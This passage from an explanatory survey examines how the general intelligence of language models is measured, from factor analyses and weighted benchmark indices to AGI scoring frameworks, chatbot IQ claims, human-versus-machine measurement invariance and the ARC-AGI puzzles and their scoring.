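Shared training data is harder to assess. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which might make the scores correlate without any shared reasoning mechanism. But if every model had learned from the same text in the same way, the text couldn't explain why some did better than others. It is more plausible that scores correlate because some developers collect more or better data, which helps their models with law, medicine and history all at once. Scores could also correlate because some developers prepare their models more than others do for well-known benchmarks. None of these studies measured the training data closely enough to separate such effects from a general ability.

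### Kearns's attempt to separate size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken model size for a general ability. He examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include recognising sarcasm, working out what shape a piece of code draws, and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

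An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, and size accounted for nearly half of the differences in models' scores on it. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which has two parts:

ability = (effect of size × logarithm of parameter count) + the part that size doesn't predict

adjusted task score = (weight of each ability × amount of that ability, added up) + error

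The first line lets larger models have more of each ability without treating size itself as an ability. The second lets a task have its own quirks, so a confusing question format doesn't have to count as a lack of ability.

"Adjusted" means corrected for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale. The adjustment is based on the logarithm of (score − c) ÷ (1 − score), where c is the score that guessing would earn (0.25 on a test with four options). On such a test, going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for almost three times as much as going from 60 to 65, which makes sense because it halves the remaining errors.

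In the new model, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The first is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks that need some grasp of meaning, such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks with many steps to follow. Each improves mainly at larger AI model sizes than the one before.

Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but this is stronger than his results support. When he adjusted for flattened scores but left size out of the analysis, he got almost the same three factors as when he included it, explaining 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the variance. The adjustment therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size seems to have made little difference.

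Removing the effect of size also left much of the positive manifold in place. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about as high as in human mental tests. When Kearns hid one task at a time and tried to predict the best models' scores on it, predictions from size alone were much less accurate than those from either method of estimating abilities from the other tasks.

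| Method of prediction | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other tasks | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64). Including size improved two measures of fit that balance accuracy against complexity, but slightly worsened measures of how closely the model reproduced the observed correlations. Kearns says his analysis can't establish what causes the scores. The approach is still a sensible way to separate size from ability, and his results are good evidence that size matters, but they don't rule out a general factor.

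### Indices with weights chosen by hand

Public rankings usually take a weighted average instead of using factor analysis. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the company whose scores Zhu and Haznitrama and colleagues used. Version 5, introduced in October 2026, has four categories that each count for a quarter of the total (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Category | Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
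| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that produce files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automating work across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answering questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% |
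| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

These weights are a judgement about how much each kind of work matters. No correlation could show that coding should count for 25 per cent rather than 40. Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, calls the index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but warns that it may not suit every use. The index covers mainly English text, and the company tests images, speech and other languages separately.

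The choice of weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose Quill, the imaginary model from earlier sections, competes with another imaginary model, Heron.

| Category | Quill | Heron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | 70 | 50 |
| Coding | 50 | 70 |
| Science | 40 | 60 |
| General | 60 | 30 |
| **Total with 25% for each category** | **55** | **52.5** |
| **Total with 40% for coding and 20% for each of the others** | **54** | **56** |

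Heron has overtaken Quill only because the weights changed; both models' answers are the same as before. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, Quill leads until coding counts for more than a third of the score. Publishing that threshold would be more useful than declaring a winner, because a law firm and a software company could each check whether coding matters enough to them to favor Heron. A model is certain to keep its lead under any weights only if it scores at least as well as the other model in every category.

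A benchmark's stated weight can also differ from its real influence. A benchmark on which every model scores between 60 and 62 will barely affect the ranking, even with a weight of 25 per cent. One with scores from 10 to 90 will have far more effect at the same weight. Standardising the scores first, as in the calculation of a factor, avoids this problem, but then each model's total depends on which other models are in the table.

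Small leads at the top of the real index also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. When version 5 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus scored 46 per cent on FrontierCode and 59 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 42 and 63. Moving FrontierCode's whole weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would bring the two models roughly level. Opus led on three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models between them led on the remaining six.

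Changing the benchmarks can have a larger effect than changing the weights. Version 5 dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. In version 4.3, the best open model (one that others can download and run) was 3 points behind the overall leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, although Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model when its developer had not yet released it for download. Version 5 relies more on private tests, which are harder to prepare for, but this can't fully explain the wider gap, because the gap was largest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which aren't private.

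An index can still be useful for prediction. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. On four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, a small improvement but unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, however, which fitted the data less well, the single index did better than the three factors. The eleven benchmarks included the other work benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict performance at work.

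## Giving machines tests made for people

The makers of a benchmark index choose its weights according to which kinds of work they think matter. Some researchers have instead taken their list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence so that they can compare machines with people, and some websites even give chatbots an IQ. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, these comparisons need a suitable group of people to compare the machine with and evidence that the test measures the same ability in both.

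### From a map of human abilities to an AGI score

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is the general factor, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, learned knowledge and processing speed, and the bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series. Psychologists derived these layers from more than a century of factor analysis, grouping two tests under the same broad ability when people's scores on them were especially closely related. Most major intelligence tests since around 2000 have followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

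*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a map of human cognitive abilities to score machines. Its standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, and each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 per cent of the score.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
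| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
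| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, working out what other people believe two, planning one, and adapting to an unstated rule one. GPT-5 missed two of the four induction points and the point for adapting.

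Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they couldn't retain new information between sessions. Users can partly get round this by pasting relevant information into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory, because long prompts are expensive and can't hold weeks of accumulated experience. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure memory alone, but it is hard to say what counts as a workaround. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is also using a strength to compensate for a weakness, and the researchers ran GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason this way.

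GPT-5's score of 57 per cent doesn't show how close it is to an ordinary adult, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a sample of people. They say that 100 per cent stands for someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many educated adults would probably fall short of 100, but nobody knows by how much. The score also depends on the grader, because the framework describes kinds of task instead of fixing a set of questions. This lets anyone assess a model with the best tests available and makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

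In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. The 57 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

### How far one ability can make up for another

The total also depends on how one averages the ten abilities. On a scale of 0 to 100 for each, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, which is 57, so ten extra points in mathematics fully make up for ten fewer in memory. They acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it.

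The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both rules in one family:

mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and lower values of p give the weakest scores still more influence. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

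| Rule | GPT-5 | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | A gain in one ability fully makes up for an equal loss in another. |
| Geometric mean | 0% | Strengths can partly make up for a weakness, but never for the complete absence of an ability. |
| Lowest score | 0% | Nothing makes up for the weakest ability. |
| Fourati's coherence measure | about 24% | No single rule is right, so the total should average over lenient and strict ones. |

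Fourati's table gives the geometric mean as 16 per cent because he replaces zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. (He also starts from a total of 58 per cent instead of 57.) If he had chosen a number a million times smaller, the result would have been about 4 per cent, so the 16 per cent reflects his choice of number rather than GPT-5's ability. His main figure depends less on that choice and would still be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

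The strict rules also give odd results. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean would barely change, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39 per cent. Raising the memory score further to 30 would bring the geometric mean only to 54 per cent. It is hard to believe that the first point of memory is worth more than twice as much as the next 29. Hebb's patient, who did well on language tests after brain surgery but failed one test completely, would also score zero overall if that test were one of the ten, yet nobody would conclude that he had no intelligence.

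Fourati defends his measure by pointing out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. But the percentages come from different scales, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have removed the match. The better argument for a strict rule is that someone hiring for a job that needs all ten abilities should care most about the weakest. Someone who needs only mathematics and writing can ignore memory, though, so reporting a separate score for each ability serves both.

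### Google DeepMind's plan for a human baseline

A team at Google DeepMind mainly wants to supply the missing sample of people. Its leader, Ryan Burnell, earlier led the study that found three factors in language models' scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience, cognitive science and intelligence tests. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The team would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

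Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it many tasks for each faculty, aimed as far as possible at that faculty alone. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers and training data have had no access to them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Difficulty and format should vary, so that a system can't do well merely because multiple choice suits it.
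2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is. A system that beats 700 of 1,000 people at memory tasks is at the 70th percentile for memory.

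Whether a model has passed the "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored above online workers but far below the estimate for experts. Naming the comparison group before testing prevents developers from choosing a more flattering one afterwards.

The team's interpretation of the profiles is less satisfactory. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", and that one above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample. But few people are above the median on every faculty. If scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be, and the other ten would have significant weaknesses by the team's criterion. Evaluators could avoid this double standard by also reporting how many people score at least as well as the machine on every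 faculty.

So far this is a plan, and the three profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems. They say existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to write the missing tests.

### What an IQ means when a chatbot gets it

An IQ score is a comparison with other people. Test publishers give the questions to a large sample, set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 740 scores that high.

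TrackingAI, an independent website, gives chatbots the Mensa Norway test, a set of visual pattern puzzles. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro tied at 145 in a ranking from spring 2026. A second site, AI IQ, estimates IQs from 12 AI benchmarks instead of giving an IQ test. Its creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, converts each benchmark score into an IQ using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages the results for abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. In May 2026 this put GPT-5.5 near 136.

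No sample of people took the 12 benchmarks to set the site's IQ scale, so its numbers don't mean what human IQs mean. The site gives GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, an IQ of about 75. A person with that IQ would probably have struggled at school, but GPT-4 Turbo could write working programs and explain points of law. The site's curves may still rank models sensibly, and some buyers find them easier to follow than a table of benchmarks.

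The Mensa test has human norms, but they are meant for candidates who haven't practised. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on a test that TrackingAI had kept offline. Exposure to the public puzzles, or to discussions of them, is a plausible reason for the 20-point gap, but the offline test could also be harder than its scoring scale allows for.

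Even with good norms and fresh puzzles, a further condition has to hold. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare a human test given to a machine to a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. What the comparison needs is measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. They write it as:

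F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the test score, ξ (xi) is the ability, g is the group (people or machines), and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that if you already know how much of the ability a test-taker has, learning whether it is a person or a machine tells you nothing more about its likely score. A common way to check is to model each question separately:

score on a question = α + λ × ability + error

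The starting level α is the score expected at zero ability, and the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Practice can change α. Suppose λ is 10 for both people and machines, but people start from 40 marks and a machine trained on similar puzzles starts from 60. A person with an ability of 3 and a machine with an ability of 1 will both score 70. Researchers could still use the marks to rank machines that had practised equally, but not to compare machines with people. If the question draws on a different ability in machines, λ changes too, and even the machines' ranking may not reflect the ability the test is named after.

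Checking whether a test measures the same thing in machines as in people requires samples of both, so a single chatbot's score, however high, can't settle the question. It isn't obvious what a representative sample of machines would be, because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, thousands of public models derive from a handful of originals.

### Tests that come apart in machines

Researchers have checked invariance most directly with personality tests, where a human-like average can be very misleading. Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 to every statement, including both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". Scorers reverse the answers to statements like the second, so the 4 counts as 2 and the average is 3. According to Sühr and colleagues, human averages in one large sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a normal person even though its answers contradict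 each other.

*GYROval* (2026) reports that people's scores on statements and on their opposites correlate negatively, as they should, at between −0.69 and −0.82, while language models' scores correlate positively, at between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. They attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the usual five personality traits did not emerge from three models' answers, even though a standard consistency check gave good results.

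Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of human values also lacks it across countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. A test without it can still be useful if the scores predict what people do. But in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality predicted the behaviour of 17 models. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

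Ability tests are less exposed to this problem, because always agreeing doesn't produce right answers. Here the telling evidence is which questions test-takers find hard. In its simplest form, the standard model for such tests is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Each question has the same difficulty for everybody. If an addition problem has a difficulty of −1 and a fractions problem has a difficulty of 1, a child with an ability of 0 will get the addition problem right 73 per cent of the time and the fractions problem right 27 per cent of the time. A machine that gets the addition problem right 27 per cent of the time and the fractions problem right 73 per cent of the time has the same expected total as the child, but no single ability value fits both of its results.

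*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that can interpret pictures with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, on six tasks that psychologists had already validated. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Flat shapes were easier for children to rotate mentally and solid shapes were easier for models, though every model, including GPT 5.3, was close to chance on mental rotation. Within each task, the correlations between difficulty for children and difficulty for models were mostly positive but small.

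Other comparisons of what people and models find hard give mixed results, which depend on how varied the tasks are. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), people and models tended to agree on which puzzles of a given type were harder, as judged by people's response times and the length of models' reasoning, but they disagreed across types. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no relation between experts' difficulty ratings and what models got wrong, though an expert's rating is only a guess at what people would find hard. For deliberately confusing code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between people's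 accuracy and that of small models trained to reason, and almost none for other models.

### The NeuroCognition battery

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose factor analysis of 156 models found one dominant factor, built the NeuroCognition benchmark to test more basic abilities. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions and gave them to ten models in both text and pictures.

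- **Raven's Progressive Matrices** test abstract reasoning. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and works out what belongs in the gap.
- **Spatial Working Memory** involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. Once a token turns up, the next one appears in a different box, so a good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors: someone who finds them all in 40 guesses, 4 of them avoidable, gets 0.9.
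- **Wisconsin Card Sorting** tests flexibility. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match is right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

The best models equalled or beat people on the text versions of all three tests. Most models did worse with pictures, whereas people found the picture version of the matrices much easier. People averaged 81 per cent on the picture puzzles in earlier research by the puzzles' creators. On multiple-choice puzzles made of letters and symbols, people averaged 43 per cent, GPT-5 scored 54 per cent and Grok 4 Fast scored 69 per cent. Anyone who says models are better or worse than people at Raven's matrices therefore has to specify the format.

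Models came closest to people on card sorting. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no credit for adapting to unstated rules, an ability they illustrate with the same test. The two teams may have presented the cards differently, but the contrast shows how much a score for one ability can depend on the tester's choices.

The box-searching test separated people and models most clearly. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. Models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information and models struggle to work with information they already have. The results could be explained about as well by models misreading the pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture,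 which suggests that it could work with the information once it had read it correctly. And since no model took the test from memory, the results can't show that models are good at remembering.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests each test-taker found hard. Agreement between two people was typically about 0.79. Agreement with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. The researchers take this as a sign that the top two models share some structure with human cognition. It may only mean that those two had fewer unusual weaknesses that would change the order of difficulty, since almost any player finds it harder to search twelve boxes than eight. The comparison also included only 11 human participants, and only 9 for the symbolic matrices.

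### Whether it matters how a machine gets the answer

Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system can do, not how it does it. This is the best reply to the worries about invariance, and it agrees with Chen and colleagues' argument that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. If a machine handles every kind of mental task as well as people do, it would be strange to deny its ability because it does better on fractions than on addition.

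The reply works for the tasks that evaluators test. But an IQ test contains a few dozen puzzles that nobody needs solved. They matter because people who solve them also tend to do well at much else. Psychologists established that link by studying people, so it has to be established again for machines. Among Haznitrama and colleagues' models, the average over all three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, the classic measure of general reasoning in people, correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09. Both figures are rough because there were so few models, but anyone who had used matrix scores to pick the cleverest model, as one might with people, could easily have chosen badly.

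Sühr and colleagues propose replacing human tests with tests for traits that distinguish machines from one another. Such tests could predict a model's behaviour better, but they couldn't show whether it matches a person, as most definitions of AGI require. A broad comparison like DeepMind's could show this because it would observe each of the ten faculties directly instead of inferring nine from one.

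## Testing with unfamiliar problems

Intelligence tests rely on candidates not having practised, which nobody can safely assume of a model trained on much of the internet. Another approach is to write problems that are new to every system and measure how quickly each one learns to solve them. The best-known attempt is the ARC series of puzzles and games, which François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

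### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much skill as they like, either by building the solution into a system or by giving it so much practice that hardly anything in the task is new to it. Suppose a courier firm wants a program that finds routes in one town. A programmer could type in the best route between every two addresses, or the program could learn the routes from millions of recorded journeys. On the first day, either version would beat a new driver with a map. If the firm moved to another town, the driver would soon be useful again, but the programs would need an entirely new set of routes or recorded journeys.

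Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which compares what a system achieves with what it was given. Leaving out an average over the different courses of practice a system might follow, his definition is:

intelligence = average over all tasks of [ω × θ × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- θ (theta) is the level of skill the system has to reach, and ω (omega) is how much that skill is worth to the tester.
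- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system had built in from the start.
- E, for experience, is the share that practice supplied. Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system counts.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that the system still has to work out, even given its built-in knowledge and the best solution to the practice problems.

These are shares of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that performs the task at level θ. If H(S) is the length of that program, and H(S | X) is the extra length needed by someone who already has X, then:

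P = (H(S) − H(S | system before practice)) ÷ H(S)

GD = H(S | system before practice, best solution to the practice problems) ÷ H(S)

For example, suppose that two systems reach the same level at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and that ω and θ are both 1.

| System | Built in | Supplied by practice | Left to work out | GD ÷ (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 bits | 300 bits | 100 bits | 0.11 |
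| B | 100 bits | 400 bits | 500 bits | 1.00 |

A benchmark would give A and B the same score, but by Chollet's definition B's success counts nine times as much.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they depend on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. P and E are hard even to estimate for a language model. Chollet deals with this by keeping both low for every test-taker, using problems that need only very basic knowledge and come with only a few examples.

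The definition may also be too narrow. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

### New to the system, or new to its developer

A problem can be new to a system but familiar to the people who built it. For example, the programmer of ANALOGY, a 1960s program, had written the solution to its puzzles into the code. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations the system hasn't seen "system-centric" generalisation. He wants to measure "developer-aware" generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

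Searching the training data is not enough to check that a problem is new, because it would not reveal a built-in solution like ANALOGY's. Testers also have to keep the nature of the problems from the developer, or write the problems after the system is finished. Language models add another difficulty because their training data includes millions of people's explanations of how they solved problems. A problem that is new to the company's engineers may already be explained there.

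### Two versions of the puzzles

Puzzles in the 2019 version, now called ARC-AGI-1, typically show two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "objects fall down", and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or factual knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Children usually have this knowledge before the age of four. The test is meant to isolate the ability to infer something new from very little evidence, so every puzzle has its own rule.

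The table combines results from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the later competition report by Chollet and colleagues, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The scores come from private or semi-private puzzles, but not always from the same set.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | |
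| Early 2024 | Best system so far | about 34% | |
| Late 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 76% and 88% | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | | 31% |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | | 52.9% |
| Early 2026 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | | 85% |

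The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best ARC score rose by only 14 points. This is good evidence that the puzzles needed something that more training alone wasn't providing. Scores jumped when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, either by exploring many lines of reasoning or by briefly retraining on the puzzle's own examples. The preview of o3 used enormous computing power to do this, scoring 76 per cent at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88 per cent at about $20,000 per puzzle.

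By then ARC-AGI-1 had known weaknesses. Teams in 2020 had between them solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, so about half the test did not require much abstract reasoning. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and returned about 10,000 scores, which let teams tune their systems to the hidden set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also points out that most of the puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning.

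ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but was meant to isolate the ability to combine rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. Other puzzles have rules that depend on context, or steps that the solver can't predict without carrying out the earlier ones. The o3 setting that solved 53 per cent of the first version solved 3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5 per cent as probable noise.

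That collapse shows that o3 could solve only fairly simple new puzzles. Its earlier success may still have been real, because people also found the new puzzles harder, taking 2.7 minutes on average when they had solved many of the old ones almost instantly. Within a year, models were scoring highly on the second version too. Chollet and colleagues suspect that training on similar puzzles helped, but they can't say how much.

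### Games without instructions

On 25 March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one game, cd82, the player has to discover that a container can be turned and dipped in paint, and that the aim is to copy the pattern in the top left corner.

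According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, this version targets four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, inferring the goal, and planning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also tested levels with programs that pressed buttons at random, aiming for a success rate of no more than one in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for introductory levels.

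To check that two games are different enough, the designers ask whether one program that solves both could be at most half as long as two separate solution programs combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar. This test follows Chollet's definition, since a short joint program means that solving one game provides much of the solution to the other.

The threshold is lenient, however. Suppose two games each need a 1,000-line program, and the programs share 900 lines. A joint program would need 1,100 lines, which is 45 per cent shorter than the combined 2,000, so the games would pass. If all the programs are as short as possible, the joint one can never be more than 50 per cent shorter, because it has to be at least as long as the longer of the two. The rule catches near-duplicates, and the designers have to judge subtler similarities themselves, including similarities to existing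 video games.

The Foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, and the Foundation doesn't count scores on them as official results. To show how little such a score can prove, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves.

### Working out a score

A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

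level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it. A level's score can't exceed 1.15, which limits the effect of lucky shortcuts. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. A system completes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last.

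| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | Failed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **4.75** |

The game score is 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32 per cent. Without the squaring it would be 43 per cent, and a plain count of completed levels would give 80 per cent. Because the system missed the last level, it could not have scored more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent, however efficiently it played the others. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

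These rules are slightly more generous than the originals. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and no level could score above 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation changed this in April 2026 because one unusually lucky person could set a baseline that was hard for anyone to match.

### What the early models got wrong

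The technical report lists four scores at release: 0.50 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 0.10 for xAI's Grok-4.20. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls the contrast with human scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure to get the result they wanted. One complaint is that squaring penalises systems that are somewhat less efficient than people.

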